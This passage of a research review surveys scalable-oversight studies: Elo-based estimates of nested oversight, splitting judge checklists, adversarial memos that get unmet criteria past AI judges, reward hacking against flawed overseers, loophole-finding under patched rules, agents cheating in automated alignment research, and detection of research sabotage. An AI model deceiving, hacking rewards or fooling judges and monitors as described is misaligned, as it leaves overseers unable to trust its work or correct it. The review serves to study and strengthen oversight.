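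The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points more capable than the overseer, a gap at which Arena users would prefer the opponent's answers about ten times out of eleven. In these estimates, the overseer can work through intermediate models wherever that improves the odds.

| Game | Effect of rising general capability | Success at a gap of 400 (%) |
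|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Villagers improve faster than the killer | 13.5 |
| Code game | Opponents start lower but improve faster | 10.0 |
| War game | Monitors improve faster than the escaping model | 9.4 |

Success falls further as the opponent gets stronger. Engels and colleagues estimate that it is near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in debate, where it levels off at around 50% because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing. It looks far better than the other results only because random players almost never win the other three games.

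The debate ratings count both debaters as the opponent, although one of them is defending the right answer. A more capable model should be better at defending both right and wrong answers, and the improvements may cancel out. The flat line for debaters is encouraging for debate as a method and fits the finding by Khan and colleagues that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but it does not show that models stop getting better at defending false answers.

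The steep line for opponents in the code game mostly reflects programming skill. A flaw counted only if the program still passed its existing tests but failed on one particular input, and an opponent that could not produce such a flaw in five attempts lost automatically. More capable models produced more flaws that met these conditions, but overseers caught those flaws about as often whether a weak or a strong model had written them, so the stronger models were no better at concealment.

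### Nested oversight and the best number of levels

If a model cannot oversee a much stronger one directly, it might oversee one that is only slightly stronger. That model, once trusted, could oversee the next, and so on up to the much stronger model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It fails if any level fails, so they calculate its overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each level.

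In an invented example, an overseer is rated 400 points above an opponent of equal general capability, and each extra point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The target is 400 points more capable than the first trusted model, so if that model oversees the target directly, the two have equal ratings.

| Levels | Gap at each level | Overseer's lead | Success at each level (%) | Success at every level (%) |
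|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76 | 58 |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82 | 56 |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85 | 52 |
| 8 | 50 | 350 | 88 | 37 |

Splitting the capability gap into two levels improves oversight because each level succeeds 76% of the time, and 71% would be enough to match a single step. Four levels do worse than two because each would have to succeed 87% of the time to match, and the smaller gap raises the rate only to 85%. An overseer still loses one game in eleven to an opponent of its own capability, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail at some level.

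The best number of oversight levels depends on the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally capable. Without that advantage, each level succeeds at most half the time, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best. For example, one step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps succeed 6% of the time. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of levels approaches the gap multiplied by ln(10)/400. This is one level for about every 174 points, or about nine levels for a gap of 1,500 points.

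In the real games, the two roles improve at different rates, so the best number of levels also depends on where the chain starts. For Mafia, debate and the war game, the best number rises with the gap. In the code game, two levels are best over a middle range of gaps, but beyond that range the opponents' steeper line overtakes the overseers' and one level is best again.

Based on these calculations, Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from added capability than its opponent does. That advice is sensible even if the percentages are wrong, as they might be for several reasons.

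### Whether one score can describe a model

The method describes each model's general capability with one number, which works fairly well for ordinary benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores on twelve benchmarks. Linear models predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better with several factors than with one, but another type of predictive model did better with one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly finds that one score predicts results well but misses specialisation, such as when a model is strong at code and weak at vision.

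Models trained to reason at length may fit a single scale less well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models after reasoning models arrived. With so few models, the drop is only suggestive. Engels and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

Detecting or telling lies may depend on abilities that benchmarks and user votes hardly measure. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) had ten models play 14,000 games of a reduced Mafia. A detective who knows the killer's identity and the killer both address a villager, who must decide which of them to believe. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing and worse than the much smaller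 Llama 3.1 8B. In the Mafia games of Engels and colleagues, however, more capable models were generally better villagers.

Costa and Vicente also needed a different formula:

log-odds that the killer wins = v × (m − d)

Here m is the killer's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. When v is close to zero, the result is close to a coin toss however skilful the killer is. Two Elo ratings cannot represent this, because a given rise in the opponent's rating shifts the log-odds by the same amount against every overseer. Costa and Vicente's formula predicted held-out results well on the whole, but its errors were largest where it gave the killer a high chance of winning, which is also where forecasts about much stronger opponents fall.

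Results from other games are mixed. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso) tested 18 models in a game about finding impostors on a spaceship. According to the paper's announcement, frontier models seemed to win more because they were better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. The pattern in Mafia was the opposite, with overseers gaining more. In *SocialGym* (2026), hidden-role games ranked models in the same order as the whole collection of games, which supports a single scale. On simple payoff games, though, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version came last, 166 Elo points behind.

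**Skill and willingness.** A model can also get a low rating as the opponent because it refuses to play the part. Engels and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of the war game because it often refused to take part. Models that do play differ widely in how readily they deceive. In *Four Bridges* (2026), the player who knew which room was deadly deceived the others in anywhere from 6% of games (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 100% (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6). Rates varied almost as much among models from the same developer. A line fitted through such models may partly reflect differences in their safety training. Winning is also an imperfect sign of deception, so Mirakhor (2026) built a version of Among Us in which players report their beliefs during meetings, to separate deception from winning by other means.

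### What passes from one level to the next

Multiplying the chances assumes that levels succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues tested only single-level games, and they acknowledge that dependence between levels could either compound errors or weaken them.

Shared blind spots alone would not necessarily hurt the chain. In the invented two-level example, both levels succeed 58% of the time if their failures are independent, but 76% of the time if they always fail on the same occasions. Inherited damage is more worrying. Suppose the first level appears to succeed but leaves a flaw that lowers the newly trusted model's rating as an overseer by 100 points. The second level then succeeds 64% of the time instead of 76%, and the whole chain succeeds 49% of the time, slightly less often than one direct step. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that supervising models can inherit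 the biases of the models they watch, and that supervisors that adopt each other's judgements can fail together.

A larger gap in the argument is that success in the games means winning once, for example by spotting a flaw in one program, while nested oversight requires a stronger model that can be trusted to supervise the next. Catching a model's flawed program doesn't make the model trustworthy, and none of the four games includes the training that would have to make it so.

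Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of models without an opponent. They started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that labelled chess puzzles, trained a larger student on its labels, and made each student the teacher of the next until they reached a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Puzzles the 14-billion-parameter student solved (%) | Taught directly by the smallest model | Taught through the chain |
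|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen labels | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| The same number of labels, chosen by a trained filter | 44.1 | 48.2 |

The chain helped in both cases, and it helped more with the filter. This supports the idea that small steps can work better than one large step. But the filter learned from puzzles with known answers, the teachers' mistakes were ordinary ones, and the experiment did not include students that act to appear better than they are.

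### Opponents that were only told to deceive

Engels and colleagues prompted models to act as opponents. They would have preferred to train the models to win, but many were proprietary and they could not fine-tune them. Like the untrained debaters in earlier experiments, these opponents had no practice at exploiting a particular overseer's mistakes. This lack of training may be why stronger models hid flaws no better than weaker ones in the code game.

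Training could change the slopes as well as lower the overseer's chances. In Wang's experiments, how long a judge resisted hacking seemed to depend more on its quality than on the capability gap, and judges that started with similar accuracy ended with very different false-positive rates. A rating from games against instructed opponents would not have revealed those differences. Overseers could also improve with training, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

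The war game is the least like real work. Players submit five actions per simulated month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash determines what those actions achieve, so every win rate in this game depends partly on how it judges whether an escape is plausible. Debate and the code game resemble tasks that developers already give to AI judges, so their slopes are probably more informative.

### Beyond the models tested

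The listed models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. All four headline percentages are for a 400-point gap and are therefore extrapolations. The claim about gaps of 1,000 points extends the lines to nearly four times the tested range.

Small errors in a slope matter at that distance. Suppose a fitted line gives an overseer a 10% chance of winning against an opponent 400 points more capable. The chance is 16% if the opponent's rating actually rises by a quarter of a point less for each point of general capability, and 6% if it rises by a quarter of a point more. The extrapolations also assume that neither side reaches its upper plateau. Oversight would be easier than predicted if the opponent stopped improving, and harder if the overseer did.

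Engels and colleagues hope that better versions of these estimates will eventually yield a failure rate for oversight, like those regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear reactors. They point out that the risk of failure accumulates if a developer has to repeat the process. A chain that works 90% of the time has about a 48% chance of working seven times in a row. The estimates from their four games are too uncertain for such a safety decision, but their method of measuring slopes could be applied to more realistic tasks.

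Nobody appears to have rerun the four games with the much stronger models of 2026. Later work such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the framework as background without testing it. The closest independent check is *FormalJudge* (2026), which paired Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, as judges and as agents whose records contained deception. The AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew, and small judges did worse than large ones. Both trends match the direction of the Elo curves.

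The same experiment shows how much the slope depends on the overseer's task. When the judge model only picked out individual facts and a logic solver combined them into a verdict, even the smallest judge caught deception by the largest agents far more reliably than the best ordinary judge did. The improvement was greatest against the largest agents. This method requires rules that reduce to separate, checkable facts, which is realistic for an agent's record of actions but less so for a long argument about a disputed claim.

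## Deliberate attacks in tests and the defences built from them

The opponents in those games only had instructions to deceive. In other tests, researchers search deliberately for outputs that a judge wrongly accepts, then change the oversight method to stop them. The hope is that repeating this will produce methods that hold up against models nobody has tested yet. That conclusion needs four premises:

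1. The failures that researchers find are representative of those that training or a capable model would find.
2. Each fix removes the cause of the failure and not just the example.
3. The fix survives a renewed attack by someone who can adapt to it.
4. The fixes also cover failures that nobody has seen.

If a premise fails, looking for failures can still improve oversight, but good test results become weak evidence about the next model.

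### Splitting a long checklist

A judge that has to check many requirements at once may not check them all properly. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate published research and experts grade the attempts against long lists of criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 judged one submission on 116 criteria, either all in one call or in a separate call for each criterion, which the researchers call sharding. Every call included the whole submission.

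They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the experts each mark half of the criteria as met, they will agree on half of them by chance. A kappa of 0.60 then means they agree on 80% of the criteria, and a kappa of 0.79 means about 90%.

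Opus scored 0.60 with one call and 0.79 with separate calls. Letting the single call write more, and telling it to work through the criteria one at a time, did not change its score. The output limits were not strictly equal, since the single call could write at most 8,000 tokens for all 116 criteria, while each separate call could write up to 1,500 for one. But this is unlikely to explain the gap, because the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.86 when it judged criteria in groups of 32, which takes four calls that can write only 6,000 tokens in total under the standard limit. Sonnet scored 0.70 with a single call and 0.73 with one criterion per call, which used about 23 times as many input tokens as the groups of 32. Moderate groups can therefore be more accurate than splitting the list completely, while using fewer input tokens.

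The gain was smaller for legal documents, which lawyers had graded against rubrics. The judge also had to read the source contract, typically about 34,000 tokens long. Across 13 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 0.61 with one call, 0.63 with one call and a larger budget, and 0.66 with the criteria split into groups of four.

Akinwande and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of the judge's attention:

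chance of catching a failure = ρ × g(b ÷ n) × h(n)

Here ρ is the chance that the evidence reveals the failure at all, b is a call's budget, and n is the number of criteria the call covers. The function g rises with the budget per criterion. The function h stays near one until n exceeds the judge's capacity, then falls. A larger budget raises g but leaves h unchanged. Splitting lowers n, which raises h.

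If this is right, splitting should help only an overloaded judge, and the tests mostly agree. It did not help in these cases:

- **Items the judge can check by direct reading.** Opus reviewed up to 64 code patches in one call without becoming less accurate, and splitting them made it slightly worse.
- **Easy checks.** Judges compared up to 30 simple facts with an encyclopedia article about as well in one call as in several.
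- **A list within the judge's capacity.** Splitting 22 questions about clinical trials raised the kappa of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.34 to 0.42 but did nothing for stronger models.
- **Too little room to work.** On a set of multiplications, one call with a larger budget and step-by-step instructions made no errors.

Direct evidence that overloaded judges skip criteria is mixed. When Sonnet 4.6 had to report what it had checked, it listed 16% of the criteria on one submission and 27% on another, but all of them on the submission with 116 criteria. These self-reports may also be wrong.

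### Choosing the most flattering presentation

Akinwande and colleagues then attacked the overloaded judge. An AI attacker wrote eight covering notes for the same submission without changing the work, each arguing that it met every criterion, and kept the note that got the judge to accept the most criteria. On one submission, selecting the note this way raised the share of unmet criteria that Opus accepted from 8% to 30%. Splitting the criteria reduced that share to 4%.

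This reduction of 26 percentage points in wrongful acceptance was the largest among four submissions. The average reduction from splitting was nine points, so the other three submissions averaged about three. On one of those three, selection had raised wrongful acceptance from 15% to 41%, and the published average implies that splitting reversed at most about ten points of that increase. The researchers suggest that splitting works less well where the evidence does not clearly show whether the work meets a criterion.

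The same attack worked on code that the judge could check by reading it directly. When the attacker chose among eight descriptions of a patch, the judge cleared 44% of defective patches, up from 12%, and splitting made no clear difference. Overload is therefore one cause of this vulnerability, which splitting removes, but selection can also fool a judge that is not overloaded.

### Persuasion on single criteria

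On the legal tasks, the attacker's memo argued that each criterion was met. With the most effective of six memos, Opus accepted 51% of the criteria that lawyers had marked as unmet, compared with 33% without a memo. Splitting reduced this to 40%. It made the judge examine each criterion, but the judge still saw only arguments in favour.

The researchers therefore added an opponent that argued, for each criterion, that the work did not meet it. Wrongful acceptance fell to 16%, lower than the 26% for a split judge that had seen no memo. A majority vote of three judges told to demand evidence lowered the rate only to 37%, so the counter-argument helped more than extra scepticism did.

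The attacker had chosen these memos for their effect on the undefended judge. In a harder test, it attacked each defence separately for five rounds. After each round it learned which criteria the judge still rejected and rewrote the memo to target them.

| Unmet criteria accepted in at least one of five rounds (%) | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all criteria | 52 | 96 |
| Split criteria | 55 | 96 |
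| Split criteria, with an opponent | 39 | 56 |
| Split criteria, two sides and a call to settle disputes | 58 | 92 |

Splitting alone did not protect against an adaptive attacker. The opponent helped, but the attacker still succeeded on 39% of the criteria with the stronger judge. The benefit disappeared when a further call settled disagreements between an advocate and a sceptic.

These totals combine successes from different rounds, so they are higher than any single memo's result. They matter most where a model can try repeatedly, as it can in training. The first round is a better guide to a single attempt. With Sonnet as judge, the first memo got 79% of unmet criteria accepted in one call and 36% with an opponent.

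The opponent also made Opus reject 24–31% of the criteria that the work met. On PaperBench, where nobody was attacking, adding an opponent to Sonnet's split calls lowered its kappa from 0.74 to 0.60. A developer would have to accept these errors all the time to protect against an attack that may be rare. The adaptive test used only 12 documents for Opus and 18 for Sonnet, all from the same legal tasks, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

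### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment that, unlike the sharding tests, trained the attacker. It used a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. A model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

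During training, the model's reward came from an overseer that estimated this score. Each overseer was a short program with a known flaw:

- A lazy overseer ignored two of the six good words.
- A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words.
- A biased overseer looked at every word but underrated the similarity of two bad words to the clue.

Some overseers worked alone, while others had help from consultancy or a critic. In consultancy, the model listed the good words it was targeting with its clue. The critic, a second model trained alongside the first, named bad words likely to come up before one of those targets. The overseer then only had to check the critic's objections.

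The researchers also varied the model's incentive to exploit its overseer. In some runs the model tried only to earn the overseer's reward, while in others it got extra reward for clues that the overseer rated higher than a flawless overseer would have.

| Average true score | No added incentive | Strong incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless overseer, alone | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent overseer, alone | 2.78 | 1.73 |
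| Biased overseer, alone | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Negligent overseer with a critic | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased overseer with a critic | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The negligent overseer working alone estimated 4.22 good words without the incentive and 4.00 with it, so anyone watching its estimates would hardly have noticed that the true score had fallen by more than a third.

The critic compensated for the overseer's negligence because the overseer no longer had to look for bad words itself. The critic could not correct the bias because the overseer still had to compare the words. Both results follow from how the researchers wrote the programs. They illustrate how a fix can address one cause of failure without addressing another, but they don't show which flaws human overseers have.

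With the critic's help, even the biased overseer seems to have resisted the attack quite well, since the true score fell only from 2.60 to 2.40. But the attacker was a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a defence that survives a weak attack may fail against a slightly better one. When the researchers replaced Llama 2 with a program that drew eight random clues and picked the best one along with the most favourable targets and critiques, the same incentive cut the true score from 2.25 to 1.16.

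The experiment applies a broader proposal to measure oversight methods by trying to defeat them. A team trains a model to do the real task badly while keeping the overseer's approval, then measures how bad the work can get before approval drops. An ordinary sandwiching experiment shows whether one training run turned out well, while this adversarial version tests whether a model can find bad work that the overseer approves, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

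The team must be able to tell when the work is bad, and on the most important questions nobody can. Supporters of the proposal reply that the team can use a similar task on which it has more information than the overseer, or replace the feared harm with a harmless act that is just as hard to get past the overseer. They would also repeat the test for every new model and use, so that nobody has to extrapolate from weaker models. A substitute task helps only if it is as difficult as the original, which is a matter of judgement.

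A misaligned model might also hide its abilities during the test. Supporters expect that training with a clear reward will usually reveal these abilities, but accept that it cannot if the model never produces successful behaviour to reward.

A commenter on the CodeNames experiment in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* raised a different problem. In this game, the best objection a critic can make is always a true one, so the critic cannot defeat a good clue with a convincing but false objection. The author replied that the biased overseer covers this case, but that overseer only underrated bad words, which made objections less convincing. The experiment therefore does not test for the failure seen in debate training on mathematics, where critics learned to condemn correct solutions.

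### Which flaws training exploits

A team can find real flaws in a judge and still miss the ones that matter in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using an AI judge's verdicts as the only reward. Beforehand, they measured how often each judge accepted 14 known kinds of answer that contain no mathematics. They also measured how often the model produced each kind, and multiplied the two:

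exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this kind × judge's false-positive rate

In an invented example, a judge accepts one kind of empty answer 90% of the time, but the model writes it in only 0.1% of answers. The judge accepts a second kind 60% of the time, and the model writes it in 2% of answers. With 256 answers per step, as in the experiment, the model is rewarded on average 0.2 times per step for the first kind and about three times for the second. Training will probably reinforce the second kind first, although it would look like the smaller problem in a test of the judge alone.

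The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. The false-positive rate was still nearly as good as exposure at separating the kinds of answer the model exploited from those it did not. Testing the judge alone can therefore help identify the flaws a model will exploit, but may not show which it will exploit first.

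Lyu and colleagues then blocked one kind of answer in each of four repeated runs. In two runs they blocked the kind the judge accepted most often, and the model still exploited the same kind as before. In the other two they blocked the kind the model had exploited, and it switched to another. Blocking it delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where it could rarely earn a reward honestly. Tests on easy problems could therefore miss this behaviour, and developers most need scalable oversight on hard problems.

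But the researchers had to plant these answers in the model's earlier training data, because it almost never produced them by itself. They found only 19 among about 175,000 of its answers, and three runs without planting led to no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which of the 14 known flaws a model exploits once its answers include examples of each, but not whether it would learn to exploit the same flaws without planting. A larger model might also discover others.

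### Patches and new exploits

Blocking flaws one at a time may not exhaust them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models looked for loopholes in simulated systems of rules, and a new rule followed each loophole they found. When the researchers extended five of these simulations from 10 rounds to 100, the models reached their highest scores early but continued to find loopholes until the end. Many of the new rules banned only the visible form of an exploit, so later outputs could use the same mechanism while complying with the wording.

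Fixes for oversight methods also differ in how directly they address the cause of a failure. Prover-estimator debate removes the need to locate a hidden error, whereas the word limit in debate training only stops the critic from winning by writing more.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, made repeated attacks part of training. A model wrote its own medical practice tasks and a rubric for grading each one. Before the solver trained on a task, the method tested the rubric as follows:

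1. An attacker that could see the rubric wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible.
2. The same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. If the honest answer did not lead by at least 0.20, the model proposed new criteria, and the method kept those that favoured the honest answer.
4. The attacker tried again, for at most two rounds of repair.

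One task concerned an 82-year-old patient who needed protection against strokes. The first rubric took no points off for an answer that understated the patient's risk and recommended a reduced dose without justification. The average reward for the solver's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48 after the rubric was repaired.

Few repairs stopped the attacks altogether. After a first patch during training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). Dai and colleagues reply that repair is meant to improve a rubric, not make it unbeatable. In one set of tests, repairs made the rubrics much harder to exploit, cutting the useless answer's average lead over the honest one from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer moved ahead on a third of the tasks, but on average the rubrics still did not prefer it.

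The repaired rubrics also improved training, although the attacks account for only part of the improvement. On a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, a solver trained on the original kind of tasks and rubrics scored 0.424. Letting the tasks and rubrics evolve during training, without an attacker, raised this to 0.506, and adding the attacker raised it to 0.533. A defence that an attacker can still beat may therefore be useful during training, but it would be much less reassuring as the final check on a model that could cause serious harm.

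A third of the 12,147 exploits found during training contained false or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. A penalty can be added for each such error that somebody notices, but the number of possible errors has no obvious limit.

### Failures with a benchmark and failures without one

Researchers can more easily test a fix on unseen cases when they can measure the failure. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a study in which AI agents developed the fixes. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, such as deception, reward hacking or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

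The agents reduced all ten failures they worked on and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The leading method for each failure also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise. These results are the best support here for the premise that fixes can cover unseen cases, and they suggest that researchers should develop a fix against several versions of a failure.

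Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. An idea also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and no human idea scored above zero on three of the seven failures. The study shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than people who can also experiment.

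The agents' methods may have harmed the models in ways that the checks missed. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the test could rule out only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might undergo.

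A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the methods the study reported as best was flagged, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that handing alignment research to AI agents is riskier when people cannot reliably judge success. They worry that a safety assessment could look convincing but be wrong, even if no agent intends sabotage. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, or rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

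Combining results can introduce a further error if the studies' mistakes are wrongly treated as independent. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and its being false would make them all miss the model, the chance is at least 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the error, but here the first clear sign might be the behaviour of a dangerous model already in use.

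The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose to study failures that have benchmarks because of this argument, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. But their study also required some judgement of this kind, since people had to inspect about 25 examples and 25 model responses to decide whether each benchmark really measured deception or reward hacking.

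The study's most realistic test relied more heavily on such a judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The score came from an AI-run audit of the model's behaviour, and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose the training data. In the main experiments that audit had been an independent test, so this result is weaker evidence that the model would behave well in situations the audit does not cover.

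Bowkis and colleagues propose attacking the research process itself. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of other agents. This would show which kinds of error reviewers miss and which review procedures catch the most errors.

The hidden errors would have to resemble those agents make without instructions, and they may not. The detector that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested caught planted flaws but was of little use against flaws that ordinary training had produced. The team hiding the errors could make them more like the ones agents make without instructions by training its agent against the reviewers, as the CodeNames experiment did with its overseers. It would then know where the errors were and could see which ones training had made hard to find.

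## How negative results are reported and interpreted

Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested oversight on hidden errors of this kind in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*. AI judges had to tell original research code from versions that an earlier team had subtly sabotaged. Debate was little or no better than a lone judge. In a second method, many agents worked in parallel and each looked for one kind of sabotage. This raised the AUROC, the same measure as Wang's AUC, by about 0.09. The researchers count the second method as a success, but they state that its gain was within the noise, so the result does not establish that the method works.

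### Four findings that people call failure

People often report a null result like this one as a failure of debate. They also use "failure" when a method makes a judge worse, when an attacker gets past it, and when a proof rules something out, although these findings support different conclusions.

| Finding | Example | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detectable effect | Debate changed the smaller Qwen judge's macro-F1 by −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) | A large gain is unlikely with these models and tasks | Debate has no effect |
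| Measured loss | Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates | These debates misled this judge | Debate misleads all weak judges |
| Successful attack | Memos rewritten over five rounds got 39% of unmet criteria past Opus 4.8 despite an opponent | The defence does not stop an attacker who can retry | Ordinary training would succeed as often |
| Impossibility result | Unlabelled data cannot show whether a supervisor helps its student | Collecting more unlabelled data is pointless | A few true labels would not help |

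A developer with a similar setup can drop a method after a null result if the confidence interval for its effect is narrow and close to zero, but a wide interval means the experiment was too small to show whether the method helps.

A measured loss is stronger evidence, but it doesn't support a general conclusion until its cause is known. The first debate runs by Kenton and colleagues collapsed, for example, but a word limit on the critic was enough to prevent this.

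A single successful attack refutes the claim that nothing can fool the judge, so no significance test is needed. But a failed attack shows little unless the attacker was strong. In the CodeNames experiment, for example, a defence that held against a small language model failed against a simple random search.

An impossibility result applies to every method that meets its assumptions, including methods nobody has invented yet, but a new method may not meet them. For example, obfuscated arguments defeat a debater who has to locate the error, and prover-estimator debate removed that requirement.

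### The baseline

A method can look good or useless depending on what it is compared with. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) objected to the usual baseline for debate, in which a consultant has to defend a randomly assigned answer. Roger proposed letting the consultant choose its answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. The developer then uses whichever answer the trained consultant picks.

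Suppose a judge accepts any answer it is more than 50% confident in, and the best argument for the right answer leaves it 70% confident, while the best argument for the wrong one leaves it 60% confident. If the consultant is assigned an answer at random, the judge accepts every answer and is right half the time. An open consultant, which chooses its own answer, always defends the right one because that earns more reward, so the accepted answer is always right. If the two percentages are swapped, the open consultant always defends the wrong answer, while random assignment still gives 50% accuracy.

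Roger also described a case in which open consultancy beats debate because the judge's impressions are very noisy. A debate verdict depends on a single comparison. When the right answer's average lead is a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise on each side, the judge picks it only 53% of the time. The open consultant learns from many verdicts, so it can discover which answer does better on average. This example assumes that putting two arguments side by side does not change how convincing they are, which Roger called somewhat unrealistic.

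A researcher who had run debate experiments replied that a model trained through debate would also choose its own answer and gain the same advantage. Random assignment was meant to measure how much the judge learns, which is hard to see when deferring to the model already gives high accuracy. Roger accepted random consultancy for this purpose.

Another commenter questioned whether the right answer is more convincing when nobody argues against the wrong one. A skilled consultant could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational, and a judge who saw only that proof might accept it. In a debate, the judge would have to choose between it and a correct proof that √3 is irrational. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better than open consultancy with very capable AI systems, but considered it an open empirical question when this advantage starts to matter.

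Both baselines are legitimate. Comparing debate with random consultancy tests whether an opponent gives the judge useful information, and comparing it with open consultancy tests whether a developer should include the opponent. In the same experiment, debate can outperform random consultancy but not open consultancy.

News reports can easily omit the distinction between judges who heard a consultant and judges who had no help. Quanta Magazine reported that AI judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% in "debate-free tests". The 54% came from judges who had heard a consultant. Judges with no help scored 48%, so the gain from debate was 22 points over consultancy and 28 points over no help.

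### A common measure for different methods

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that experiments built around the judge's accuracy do not generalise from debate to other methods. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI system says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score better than most real methods with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight.

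They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by defending the right answer. In their agent score difference,

score difference = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

p(right) is the judge's confidence in the right answer after the system has defended it, and p(wrong) is the judge's confidence in the wrong answer after the system has defended that one instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the system has no incentive to be truthful.

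Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o-mini judged arguments made by three stronger models, two of which argued both with and without a calculator. For the results, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which makes the score twice the gap between p(right) and p(wrong). The table shows that gap, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Gap in the judge's confidence (percentage points) |
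|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 68–71 |
| Judge alone | 62 |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 61 |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 14–18 |

Debate beat consultancy by at least 50 points but beat the unaided judge by only seven to nine. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants had different instructions from the systems that made one-sided arguments, so the questions may not be the only cause.

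The study compared each system's overall persuasiveness with its score difference to estimate what happens as models improve. More persuasive debaters had a larger incentive to be truthful, while the trend for consultants changed direction between versions. With so few systems, these trends are weak evidence about much stronger systems.

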